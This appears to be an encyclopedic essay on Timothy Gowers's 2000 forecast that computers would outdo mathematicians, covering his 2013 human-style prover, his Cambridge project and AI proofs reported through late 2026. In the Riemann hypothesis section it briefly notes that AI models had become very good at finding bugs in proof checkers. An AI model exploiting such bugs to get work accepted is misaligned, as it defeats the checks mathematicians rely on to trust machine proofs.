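# Timothy Gowers's 2000 forecast that computers would surpass mathematicians within a century

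## What Gowers forecast in 2000, and where he said it

In 2000 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers forecast that computers would probably be better than people at proving theorems by the end of the twenty-first century, and that pure mathematics as he and his colleagues practised it would not survive the change. He made the forecast in an essay called "Rough structure and classification", whose second section is titled "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?" The essay came out of a meeting in Tel Aviv at the turn of the millennium, where some of the world's most prominent mathematicians discussed what their subject might look like in the new century (Kontorovich, 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come*). The journal *Geometric and Functional Analysis* published the contributions as a special volume, *Visions in Mathematics*.

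Gowers was then in his mid-thirties and worked at Cambridge. Two years earlier he had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under forty, for work in functional analysis and combinatorics. Functional analysis studies spaces, often with infinitely many dimensions, and operations on them. Combinatorics deals with finite collections and arrangements, such as networks or sets of whole numbers. *The Work of William Timothy Gowers* surveys his results, including one about arithmetic progressions, which are runs of evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Progressions also appear in the forecast.

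A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. The idea of proof is ancient, and Barendregt and Wiedijk describe it as deriving each statement from others already established, starting from a few accepted axioms. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. A single counterexample, an object for which the statement fails, disproves it.

Gowers's prediction was about computers finding proofs, rather than checking them. In automatic theorem proving, a person gives the computer a statement and the computer has to find a proof by itself. A proof assistant (Lean is the best known today) only checks proofs. A person writes the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts or rejects each step. Proof assistants had existed since the late 1960s, so checking by machine was not new in 2000.

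### What computers had done by then

When Gowers made his forecast in 2000, an earlier prediction about machine mathematics had already failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in the journal *Operations Research* that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They had some grounds for optimism. With Cliff Shaw they had built the Logic Theory Machine, which proved some of the theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) dates the use of computers to prove theorems from this work. But those theorems were already known, and by the end of 1968 no computer had discovered and proved an important new one.

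The first famous computer-assisted proof, in 1976, was of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinite variety of maps to nearly two thousand configurations, and a computer checked them. Plus Magazine's *Future proof* contrasts this kind of brute force with human taste, since a mathematician would rather find one principle that covers all the cases. Gamburd (2026) points out in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that humans devised the strategy and the reduction, and that everyone regarded the computer's share as tedious rather than deep. The proof was therefore not an example of automatic theorem proving. Haken remarked that the machine could have printed the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Clement Lam and his co-workers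 later used an even larger computation to rule out a projective plane of order 10, a hypothetical pattern of 111 points and 111 lines.

The Robbins conjecture was closer to what Gowers had in mind. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a short list of equations was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The question stayed open until 1996, when a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof on its own after about eight days of computing. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) quotes a press report that the computer had "for the first time, got a toehold into pure mathematics".

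"Toehold" is about the right word, because the Robbins problem suited a machine unusually well. The question and the answer both consist of equations, and a program can make progress by substituting one into another very fast. Most mathematics does not take that form. The results could also be hard to read. Gamburd mentions another of McCune's machine proofs, thirty lines long, in which nobody can follow any two consecutive lines.

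Gowers's forecast also faced a theoretical objection. Logicians had shown in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Later work on complexity suggested that even where a proof exists, finding it may take an impossibly long search. Dean and Naibo set out an updated version of this argument and conclude that discovering proofs is an inherently difficult problem. This does little to weaken Gowers's forecast, because he was comparing computers with people, who find proofs without a procedure that always works. It would take a further argument to show that the difficulty must stop machines when it doesn't stop mathematicians.

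### The three stages

Gowers began with the computers of his day, which did calculations for mathematicians but none of the thinking. He expected a middle stage next, in which computers would help greatly with proofs without threatening anyone's job. He illustrated this stage with an imaginary conversation between a mathematician and a computer, set two or three decades ahead, which puts it between about 2020 and 2030.

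The mathematician wants to know whether a large enough set of whole numbers must contain three that are evenly spaced. More exactly: fix a fraction δ greater than zero. If N is big enough, does every set containing at least δN of the numbers from 1 to N include some a, a + d and a + 2d? (It does. Klaus Roth proved this in 1953, so Gowers could judge every suggestion against a known answer.)

The computer first answers yes, for the trivial reason that any single number counts as a progression if d = 0. After the mathematician rules that out, the computer suggests induction, the standard technique of building up from smaller cases to larger ones. The mathematician finds this no help and asks for examples instead.

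The computer now becomes useful by running what Gowers calls the obvious greedy algorithm, which goes through the numbers in order and keeps each one unless it would complete an evenly spaced triple with two already kept. It drops 3, for example, because 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced. The list begins 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14, 28. The computer finds that large parts of this set are shifted copies of other parts, and that the set resembles the familiar Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for ever.

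It derives a bound from that resemblance. Each time N triples, the number of survivors only doubles, so the set keeps 16 of the first 81 numbers and 1,024 of the first 59,049. When N is a power of 3, the set keeps N^(log 2/log 3) numbers, or roughly N^0.63. Their density is N^(log 2/log 3 − 1), or about N^−0.37. A set of that density can avoid evenly spaced triples, so any δ that forces a triple to appear must be larger. The bound is correct but rather weak, because Felix Behrend had constructed much denser sets without such triples in 1946.

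Gowers commented that the machine gives the mathematician a great deal of help "while not doing anything particularly clever". His belief that such a machine was feasible is understandable, since trying the trivial case, suggesting induction, running a greedy algorithm and matching the output to a well-known set are all things a good graduate student does by habit. The machine needs a large stock of standard moves and the speed to try them. The mathematician still supplies the question, throws out the bad ideas and decides what to try next. According to Wikipedia's summary of the essay, databases of mathematical concepts and proof methods would bring this stage about, which fits the conversation well. In September 2025, Kontorovich wrote that the exchange was "eerily similar" to talking with that year's chatbots, which run on large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts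 of text).

In the passage that Gamburd quotes, Gowers imagined that the middle stage would be followed by a period when "only a very few outstanding mathematicians" could still discover proofs that computers could not. Then even they would lose their advantage. Mathematicians would be left to operate the machines and find uses for the machines' theorems, which would hardly count as pure mathematics.

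Gowers was more confident about the final stage than about the stages leading to it. He wrote that the period of the few outstanding mathematicians "might" come next, but described the final state as what there would be "in the end". He dated the conversation to within about ten years, while the only limit he gave for the last stage was the century in the section's title. He later shortened that estimate, and by 2017 he was writing of "a small number of decades" in the abstract of *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* Doron Zeilberger, a combinatorialist and a great enthusiast for computer proofs, had made a bolder forecast in 1998. He wrote in *WZ Theory, Chapter II* that computers would become self-sufficient and do all the "serious" mathematics, with people carrying on for sport.

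Some mathematicians were appalled. The anonymous blogger behind *About the title* (2013) spent many posts attacking Gowers, often personally, but two of the objections bear directly on his argument. The first is that Gowers drew all his support from his own area of combinatorics, where the statements are elementary and a nearly exhaustive search might be enough, so he had predicted the end of that area only. The second is that he wrote about proving theorems, whereas the blogger thought the most important part of mathematics was inventing definitions and spotting analogies. The blogger's example was Alexander Grothendieck's search for a "good" cohomology theory, a new tool for studying the solutions of equations, which nobody could have given to a computer as a statement to prove or disprove.

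The first complaint is fair about the conversation, which does depend on a question a computer can explore by listing numbers, but it is no reason to think machines would be limited to combinatorics. The second is right about a real limit on what Gowers claimed. A computer could be better than everyone at proving the statements people give it and still be unable to judge which statements are worth proving. The blogger took little comfort in this, because if nobody can earn a living by proving theorems, nobody will be left to invent the definitions.

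### The lecture that did not contain the forecast

The printed text of Gowers's lecture "The Importance of Mathematics" contains no prediction that computers will outdo mathematicians, although people often attribute the forecast to it. Gowers gave the lecture on 24 May 2000 as the keynote address at the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Meeting in Paris, where the institute announced a million-dollar prize for each of seven unsolved problems. The lecture and the essay are separate works, and Dickinson College's *Timothy Gowers*, a page of links for his 2015 visit there, lists them separately.

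In *The Importance of Mathematics*, computers appear only as calculators. Gowers considered colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. Trying every colouring of a network with 100 nodes would take a 52-digit number of steps, more than all the world's computers could complete in the age of the universe. He also mentioned the longest arithmetic progression of prime numbers then known, which had a little over twenty terms. A computer had found it, but the discovery did not help mathematicians determine whether such progressions can be of any length. Both examples belong to the first of the essay's three stages.

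Gowers's subject was why anyone should pay for mathematics. He imagined a finance minister who wants to keep the useful parts and cut the rest, and answered that nobody can tell in advance which parts those are, because mathematics is so interconnected. As evidence, he traced a chain of results from progressions of primes, through his own work, to the equations that describe waves and heat flow. In the second half of the lecture, he argued on cultural grounds that knowledge is worth pursuing for its own sake and that some of it is beautiful. His example was Paul Erdős and Mark Kac's theorem that the number of prime factors of a large whole number follows, in a precise sense, the bell curve.

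Gowers ended the lecture by saying that mathematicians, given the freedom to pursue their subject, would go on producing "a body of work that is important in every sense of the word". This seems odd next to an essay from the same year in which pure mathematics comes to an end. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Gowers didn't say how long mathematicians would go on producing such work, and mathematics could deserve its funding for decades and still lose its human practitioners by 2099. He was also defending research budgets to an audience that included journalists and the man who was paying for the prizes. Still, someone who heard only the lecture would have had no reason to guess at the forecast. Alain Connes, another Fields medallist, expressed the more usual view that year when, as Gamburd recalls, he called the seven prize problems "totally inaccessible to computers".

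Gowers told the lecture audience that solving a problem involves a great deal of vague reasoning, hunches and guesses. He said a sense of beauty helps, because a mathematician can often reject a line of attack as too inelegant to work. He didn't connect this to his forecast in the lecture, but it is relevant. If this is how people avoid hopeless searches like the one through the three-colourings, a computer will need either some equivalent of those hunches or a way to do without them in order to beat people at finding proofs.

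## How Gowers expected computers to get there, and how his dates moved

If a proof has 15 steps and a computer can choose from 20 moves at each step, there are 20^15 possible sequences of moves, or about 3 × 10^19. A machine that tested a billion sequences a second would need about a thousand years to try them all, and a proof one step longer would take twenty times as long. Both 15 and 20 are low estimates, because research proofs usually run to far more than 15 steps, and a mathematician can use any known theorem or define a new object at any point.

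Gowers's ideas about how computers would come to prove theorems start from this growth, which researchers call a combinatorial explosion. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, explain why it is hard to avoid. A difficult problem leads to smaller problems, which lead to others, so a program that searches freely at one level ends up searching freely at all of them. Mathematicians avoid this and find long proofs with few wrong turns, but nobody fully understands how. Gowers concluded that a computer would need the same ability, and that the way to provide it was to work out what mathematicians do and program that.

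### Two ways to build a theorem prover

This plan belongs to the human-oriented approach, which is as old as the field. Newell and Simon designed the Logic Theory Machine by studying how they proved theorems and turning their habits into rules. The machine-oriented approach relies instead on the computer's speed and memory. It took over in the 1960s, after Robinson introduced resolution, a single rule of inference that a computer can apply repeatedly to formulas in a standard form. People often found resolution proofs impossible to follow, but the method was so much more efficient than its predecessors that few researchers minded. The program that proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 was machine-oriented, and the human-oriented approach had produced no comparable result.

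Ganesalingam and Gowers thought the older approach would succeed in the long run, and used a small problem from the 1970s to show why. A group is a set with a multiplication in which every element b has an inverse, b⁻¹, and the product of the two is the identity element e. Suppose a set S inside a group contains xy⁻¹ whenever it contains x and y. The problem is to show that S contains the inverse of each of its elements.

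A program by Raymond Reiter began with an element b of S and looked for x and y in S with xy⁻¹ = b⁻¹. It first tried x = b and y = b, because "x is in S" and "y is in S" came first on its list of conditions. It then had to prove that bb⁻¹ = b⁻¹. That equation proved false when tested in a group with four elements, so the program went back, reordered its conditions and eventually reached the right choice, x = e and y = b.

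A mathematician wouldn't try that. The only element we know to be in S is b, so the only way to use the rule is to put b in both places, which shows that e is in S. Putting in e and b then gives b⁻¹. The principle is that if a fact is clearly needed and there is only one way to apply it, you may as well apply it, even if you can't yet see how it will help. Lacking this principle barely hurt Reiter's program, because it had only three conditions to handle. In a long proof the same fault would waste much more effort, but someone who judged the program only by whether it solved the problem would never notice the fault.

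Ganesalingam and Gowers therefore placed themselves at the "extreme human end" of the spectrum. They let their program do only what a good mathematician would do, and ruled out large searches and heavy calculations even when a computer could easily manage them. They hoped this restriction would force them to discover useful techniques while the problems were still simple.

### The program of 2013

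Mohan Ganesalingam had a doctorate in computational linguistics and had formally analyzed mathematical language. He and Gowers spent three years discussing the design of their program on a private blog, which grew to over a million words. They then wrote the program in about three weeks.

The program solved elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, which are sets with a distance between any two points. Ganesalingam and Gowers limited it to what they called routine problems, which a good mathematician solves easily without backtracking. This let them ban backtracking altogether. Other programs could already solve every problem it solved, so it was interesting because of how it worked.

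The program kept a list of hypotheses, which it could assume, and a list of targets, which it had to prove, and it stopped when no targets remained. It had 27 types of move in a fixed order of priority, and at each stage it made the first one that applied. It first deleted statements it no longer needed, then tidied the rest, for example by splitting "P and Q" into two statements. Next came the moves that made up most of the reasoning, which applied a hypothesis, a definition or a fact from the program's small library. Near the bottom was suspension, which means pretending to have chosen an object and working out later what it has to be. Gowers and Ganesalingam arrived at this order partly by watching their own reactions to many problems, and partly on the principle that safe moves, such as splitting "P and Q", should come before dangerous ones, such as expanding a definition, which may close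 off a shorter argument.

One of the problems was to show that the overlap of two open sets is open. A set is open if each of its points has some room around it, so that everything within a certain distance of the point is also in the set. The program worked as follows:

1. It could deduce nothing from "A is open" and "B is open" alone, so it expanded the target. Given a point x in both sets, it now had to find a distance δ such that every point closer to x than δ is in both A and B.
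2. It split the hypothesis about x in two: x is in A, and x is in B.
3. It used the openness of A to get a distance η that works for A, and deleted the hypotheses it had just used. It then did the same for B and got a distance θ. (A person would have written "similarly", but the program could not recognise the symmetry.)
4. With no other reasoning left to do, it suspended δ and worked backwards. A point closer to x than δ is certain to be in A if δ is at most η, and in B if δ is at most θ.
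5. Its library contained the fact that the smaller of two positive numbers is positive and no bigger than either, so it set δ = min{η, θ} and finished.

The program never had to undo a step, but its method was fragile. When Gowers and Ganesalingam asked it to prove that the overlap of two subgroups is a subgroup, it made pointless deductions about inverses because it had no way to pick out the relevant facts. It also couldn't do proofs by contradiction. They argued that a program which used its knowledge only as people do would not get worse as they added more, but they admitted that their library was too small to test this. This was the most important claim, because a few moves and facts can't cause much of an explosion in the number of possible steps.

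Writing up the proofs was comparatively easy. The program had a sentence template for each type of move, filled in the details, and put the sentences in the order in which it had made the moves. A second pass removed repetition, so that "Since A is open and x ∈ A" became "since A is open" if the previous sentence had said that x was in A. Gowers and Ganesalingam insisted that the write-up report the program's real steps, so if the program had found a short argument after a long search, the write-up would have included the whole search.

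### Could readers spot the computer?

In March 2013 Gowers and Ganesalingam tested the write-ups on readers of Gowers's blog. They asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to prove five of the problems, without telling them why, and posted the ten human proofs and the program's five in random order. Readers commented and gave marks for clarity and style. For most of the problems they preferred the human versions, but nobody suspected that a computer had written any of the fifteen.

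In a second post, Gowers then revealed that the program had written one proof of each problem and invited readers to vote on which. They could say they were certain, were guessing or had no idea. The problem about open sets drew 1,260 votes, many of them after the website Hacker News linked to the post, and the other four drew between 322 and 476 each. About half the voters identified the program's proof, with the share ranging from 43% to 61% across the problems. Slightly under half of those who were right said they were certain.

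Since a blind guess would be right a third of the time, the readers did better than chance. They had a clue, because the program ended every proof with "we are done" and many commenters noticed that exactly one proof of each problem did. Ganesalingam and Gowers claimed only that the output was not obviously a computer's, and they acknowledged that experienced mathematicians might have done better than the average voter. The experiment is good evidence that the program's reasoning was close enough to a person's to read naturally. It couldn't show that the same kind of reasoning would work on hard theorems, which Gowers's forecast depended on.

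### The Cambridge group

Nine years later, on 28 April 2022, Gowers said in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* that the Astera Institute had given him a grant to set up a group in Cambridge, initially for about three years. The grant would pay for up to three PhD students and two postdocs, and with others already in Cambridge he expected a core team of six to ten. He also published a 54-page document on the group's aims and methods. Azerbayev (2022) responded the same day in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, delighted that a mainstream pen-and-paper mathematician was taking up the subject.

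Gowers called his approach "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", but it was the same human-oriented approach as in the 2013 program, and he still disliked any search that a mathematician would not need to make. He wrote that letting a program try silly options avoided the central question of how people prune the search so severely. The theoretical limits on algorithms did not discourage him, because mathematicians look at only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and the proofs they find have far more structure than the formal definition of a proof requires. He wanted to know which features of those proofs make it possible to find them in a reasonable time.

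He also explained why he was not using machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following written rules. He thought it was weak at reasoning, transferring skills between tasks, learning from a few examples, common sense and anything that needed real understanding. Seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he added a note in response to readers' comments, saying he had not known about progress already made on some of these.

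Gowers had modest practical hopes for the group. He thought that within a few years, with others around the world joining in, there might be programs that were useful at the level of a first-year undergraduate. He called solving difficult problems "a more distant dream". In September 2025 he published his first blog post in more than three years, about creating a database of "motivated proofs", and acknowledged that people had been asking whether the project was happening.

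### From a century to "two to three years"

After setting the end of the century as his limit in 2000, Gowers rarely gave a specific date, but his wording became steadily more urgent. In 2013 he and Ganesalingam agreed with the computer scientist Alan Bundy that automated provers would inevitably become an indispensable tool for mathematicians "in due course", a weaker prediction with no date. If his "small number of decades" of 2017 means two to four, the change would come between 2037 and 2057, about half a century before his original limit.

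Gowers's confidence seems to have come from the belief that mathematicians use methods which somebody could eventually write down, rather than from rapid progress in the field. In the abstract of a lecture for Microsoft, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, he called progress in general "disappointing" and said that the best programs could not solve many problems within reach of an averagely good undergraduate. The 2022 announcement also fits this account, since it set an undergraduate target for the next few years and gave no date for anything harder. As late as May 2025 he gave a talk called "Why are LLMs not better at finding proofs?"

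A year after that talk, he was revising his views every few months. In May 2026 he reported "a fairly large revision" in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), after the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. By July some people were saying that LLMs would obviously overtake mathematicians at everything within two to three years. Gowers replied in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a response to a statement on AI and mathematics, that this might happen that soon. But he did not rule out that "we'll get lucky" and go on doing interesting mathematics with AI's help for quite a bit longer.

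Gowers's July estimate covers more than his original forecast, over a shorter period. In 2000 he wrote about proving theorems, whereas in 2026 he meant every aspect of solving problems, and perhaps also posing them, building theories and choosing definitions. He thought AI would do all of these better than people "at some point".

In August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that LLMs still did not seem to be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. He reasoned that LLMs work so much faster than people that they would otherwise be producing far more results. He gave no new date, though he joked that the distant future was "a month from now, say", and he expected the post to be of interest before long mainly as a record of how things stood in early August 2026.

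### The objection from chess, and the bitter lesson

The anonymous blogger "sowa", who is behind *About the title*, had argued in June 2012 that Gowers was taking the wrong approach. In posts that share a page with *About some ways to work in mathematics* (2013), sowa pointed out that successful machines do not imitate people, and saw no reason for a theorem prover to copy mathematicians. No means of transport copies walking or running, and no chess computer copies human players. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, relied on a huge parallel search.

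According to sowa, Gowers answered that nobody could design such a computer without deeply understanding how people prove theorems, and that one which worked like Deep Blue could not succeed. Sowa complained that he didn't explain why. Ganesalingam and Gowers gave an explanation in their 2013 paper, where they raised the chess comparison and replied that there are different kinds of proof. The proof of the Robbins conjecture is a string of rather arbitrary steps with no sign of progress along the way, so a huge search is the only option. Mathematicians find most proofs differently, by guessing an intermediate statement, seeing why it doesn't help and using that understanding to make a better guess. Ganesalingam and Gowers thought it "almost a truism" that a program looking for such proofs would benefit from human methods.

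This was a sound argument against blind search, and nothing in 2026 contradicts the arithmetic. The mistake was to suppose that somebody would have to understand how mathematicians avoid blind search before a computer could avoid it too. A computer can also learn what to try next from a very large number of examples, without anyone writing down the rule. Gowers had described this kind of learning in his 2022 announcement, where he wrote that nobody can list the rules that distinguish a picture of a dog from a picture of a cat, but a neural network can learn to tell them apart. He didn't expect the same to work for reasoning.

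Sowa did not foresee it either. Sowa was right that a machine could succeed without anyone building human methods into it, but had nearly exhaustive search in mind and did not believe that computers could do real mathematics at all. LLMs also rely partly on imitation, since they learn from text that people wrote, including a great many proofs.

In September 2026, Gowers wrote in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers 2026) that LLMs could clearly prove interesting theorems without any of his group's insights, so the group had had to accept the "bitter lesson". The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods using more and more computing power eventually beat programs that rely on built-in human knowledge. Sutton included both search and learning among these methods, and used chess as one of his examples. Gowers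 said that he and his group had always known this might happen, but that the speed had surprised them.

He has not abandoned the work. One of its original aims was to understand how people come up with proofs, and a machine that finds proofs by other means does not provide that understanding. In 2022 he had wanted to collect what he called justified proofs, which give a plausible account of how somebody might have thought of ideas that seem to come from nowhere. He had also said that even a program limited to fairly easy problems could be valuable in teaching if it could explain how it found its answers. In the September post he still called the attempt to understand human proof-finding "a very interesting and valuable intellectual exercise", even if mathematicians can use LLMs as black boxes. But he admitted that it was "a tougher sell" without his other aim, to extend the range of problems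 that a computer could solve, of which he had written in July, "That ship has sailed now, and that saddens me."

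## What AI had proved by December 2026, set against the forecast

"Better than people at proving theorems" can mean at least three things. A computer might be better than most mathematicians at settling a statement it is given. It might be better than the best mathematicians at settling nearly every such statement. Or it might be better at all of mathematics, including choosing questions and inventing concepts.

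In his 2000 essay, Gowers forecast that computers would become better than the best mathematicians at finding proofs. He expected them to surpass most mathematicians first, and he did not predict that computers would choose the questions or invent the concepts.

### May to August 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grew only barely faster than n. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model found arrangements with more pairs by using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Nine mathematicians vouched for the proof in a companion paper, which also gave a streamlined human version. One of them,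 Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result.

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a map defined by polynomials stretches or shrinks volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, Alpöge said that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had discovered the counterexample. It is only a few lines long, so anyone who knows the algebra can check it. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, complained that for the same reason it "doesn't really teach us anything".

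On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of its next model, Astra, produced the arguments. People used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

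One of the ten results was the construction of a non-sofic group. A group describes a set of symmetries. In SiliconANGLE's plain-language account, a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite pack of cards can closely imitate it. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew whether every group was sofic until Astra produced one that isn't. Astra also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is also about groups. Other results were general theorems, such as new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions.

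### One of the ten: the multicolour Ramsey number

The multicolour Ramsey number R(3,...,3), with k threes, written r(k) here, is the smallest number of points that guarantees a triangle with all three sides the same colour when every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours.

With two colours the answer is 6. Five points are too few, because they can be the corners of a pentagon with red sides and blue diagonals, and any three corners have both a side and a diagonal among them. With six points, any one point has lines to the other five, and at least three of those lines have the same colour, say red. If a red line joins any two of the three points they lead to, those two and the first point form a red triangle. Otherwise the three points form a blue triangle.

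The same argument gives an upper bound for any number of colours. Suppose a colouring has no single-coloured triangle, and pick a point. The points joined to it by red lines can't have red lines among themselves, so they use only k − 1 colours and there are at most r(k−1) − 1 of them. This is true of every colour, and therefore

r(k) ≤ 2 + k(r(k−1) − 1).

Starting from r(1) = 3, this gives upper bounds of 6, 17 and 66 for two, three and four colours. *Problem #183* notes that, in general, r(k) is at most about e times k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

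Lower bounds come from building colourings without such triangles. The simplest construction takes two copies of such a colouring and gives all the lines between them a new colour. Any triangle has two corners in the same copy, so its sides can't all be the new colour. Each extra colour therefore at least doubles the number of points, which makes r(k) greater than 2^k. Better constructions had raised the base from 2 to about 3.17 by the time of *Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles*, and later to about 3.28.

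Each new colour multiplies the lower bound by a fixed amount, whereas the kth colour multiplies the upper bound by about k. Erdős offered $100 for deciding whether the kth root of r(k) approaches a finite limit, which would mean that r(k) grows exponentially, and $250 for finding the limit.

OpenAI's model proved that, for some positive constant c,

r(k) ≥ (c k^(1/3) / log k)^k.

The kth root of the right-hand side is c k^(1/3) / log k, which grows without limit. So r(k) is superexponential, meaning it grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power k. With the old upper bound, this puts r(k) between roughly k^(k/3) and k^k. Mathematicians now know the kind of growth, but not the exact constant in the exponent.

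The construction described in *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential* (Steiner, 2026) builds larger and larger colourings in stages. Each stage combines many copies of the previous colouring, called blocks, and each block has a list of colours that its internal lines may not use. Every point also has a label for each colour, and two points joined by a line of a given colour always have different labels for that colour.

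The hard part is colouring the lines between blocks. The rule for this uses a result from a puzzle in which players see other people's hats and must guess the colours of their own. It guarantees that the colour of a line between two blocks is on the forbidden list of exactly one of them, and that if an outside point is joined by lines of one colour to two points in a block that allows that colour, those two points have the same label for it.

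This rules out every single-coloured triangle:

- If all three corners are in one block, the triangle would already have existed at the previous stage.
- If exactly two corners are in one block, the line between them shows that the block allows the colour. Those corners must then have the same label, but the line joining them requires different labels.
- If the corners are in three blocks, exactly one block in each pair must forbid the colour, which is impossible with three blocks.

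Gowers had worked on an equivalent form of the problem years earlier, and called it a problem he "didn't necessarily expect to see solved" in his lifetime. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Steiner extended the result from triangles to all closed loops with a fixed odd number of sides. He wrote that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro had found the proof autonomously, and he claimed no part in the ideas.

### September to November 2026

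The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Clay prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with quantities such as the velocity becoming infinite after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that blowup can occur. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) reported that the paper was 166 pages long and that OpenAI had verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. Cook roughly estimated that people would have needed more than 130,000 hours to formalize it.

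Hours before the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released proofs of blowup for three related sets of equations, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The proofs built on a method from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow and lets the flow amplify them. Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, wrote that the proofs contained "significant AI input" and that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking them and had to release them much earlier than planned. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe the debate that followed over credit and over what people and machines had each contributed.

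*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written proof. The theorem stands because Lean checked a proof of it, but the 166-page written proof needs to be checked separately. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup with no outside force, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) called stronger than OpenAI's result.

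OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the 6 October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is NP-hard, so almost all computer scientists expect that no fast method can do it. The other results were checked less completely. Torres notes that on 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said many had not yet been through the standard tests for AI-written Lean proofs.

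The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how far the prime numbers deviate from their average distribution. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on one line. In August 2026 Claude tried to solve the problem but produced a partial result about the zeros instead. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

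On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

1. The formal statement, which experts had already vetted, says what the Riemann hypothesis says.
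2. The code compiles, as dozens of people had found.
3. The theorem at the end is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

The last check mattered because, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. He had just created a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability, and the community used it. By 25 November, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude had rewritten the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in about 76,000 lines, but people still could not read it as ordinary mathematics. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

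Alpöge worked with Claude for months on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so this was not automatic theorem proving. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's single-prompt results are less famous but closer to what Gowers forecast.

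Four days later OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the true exponent is 9/4. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and in November it added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean.

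Scores on fixed tests rose just as sharply. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by Epoch AI. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, QbitAI (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Unlike a company's list of solved problems, these scores reflect failures as well as successes.

### Counterexamples and the missing flood

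In August 2026, before most of these results, Gowers noticed that nearly all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by counterexamples. He warned that this category is hard to define, using as an example Ivan Vinogradov's 1937 theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

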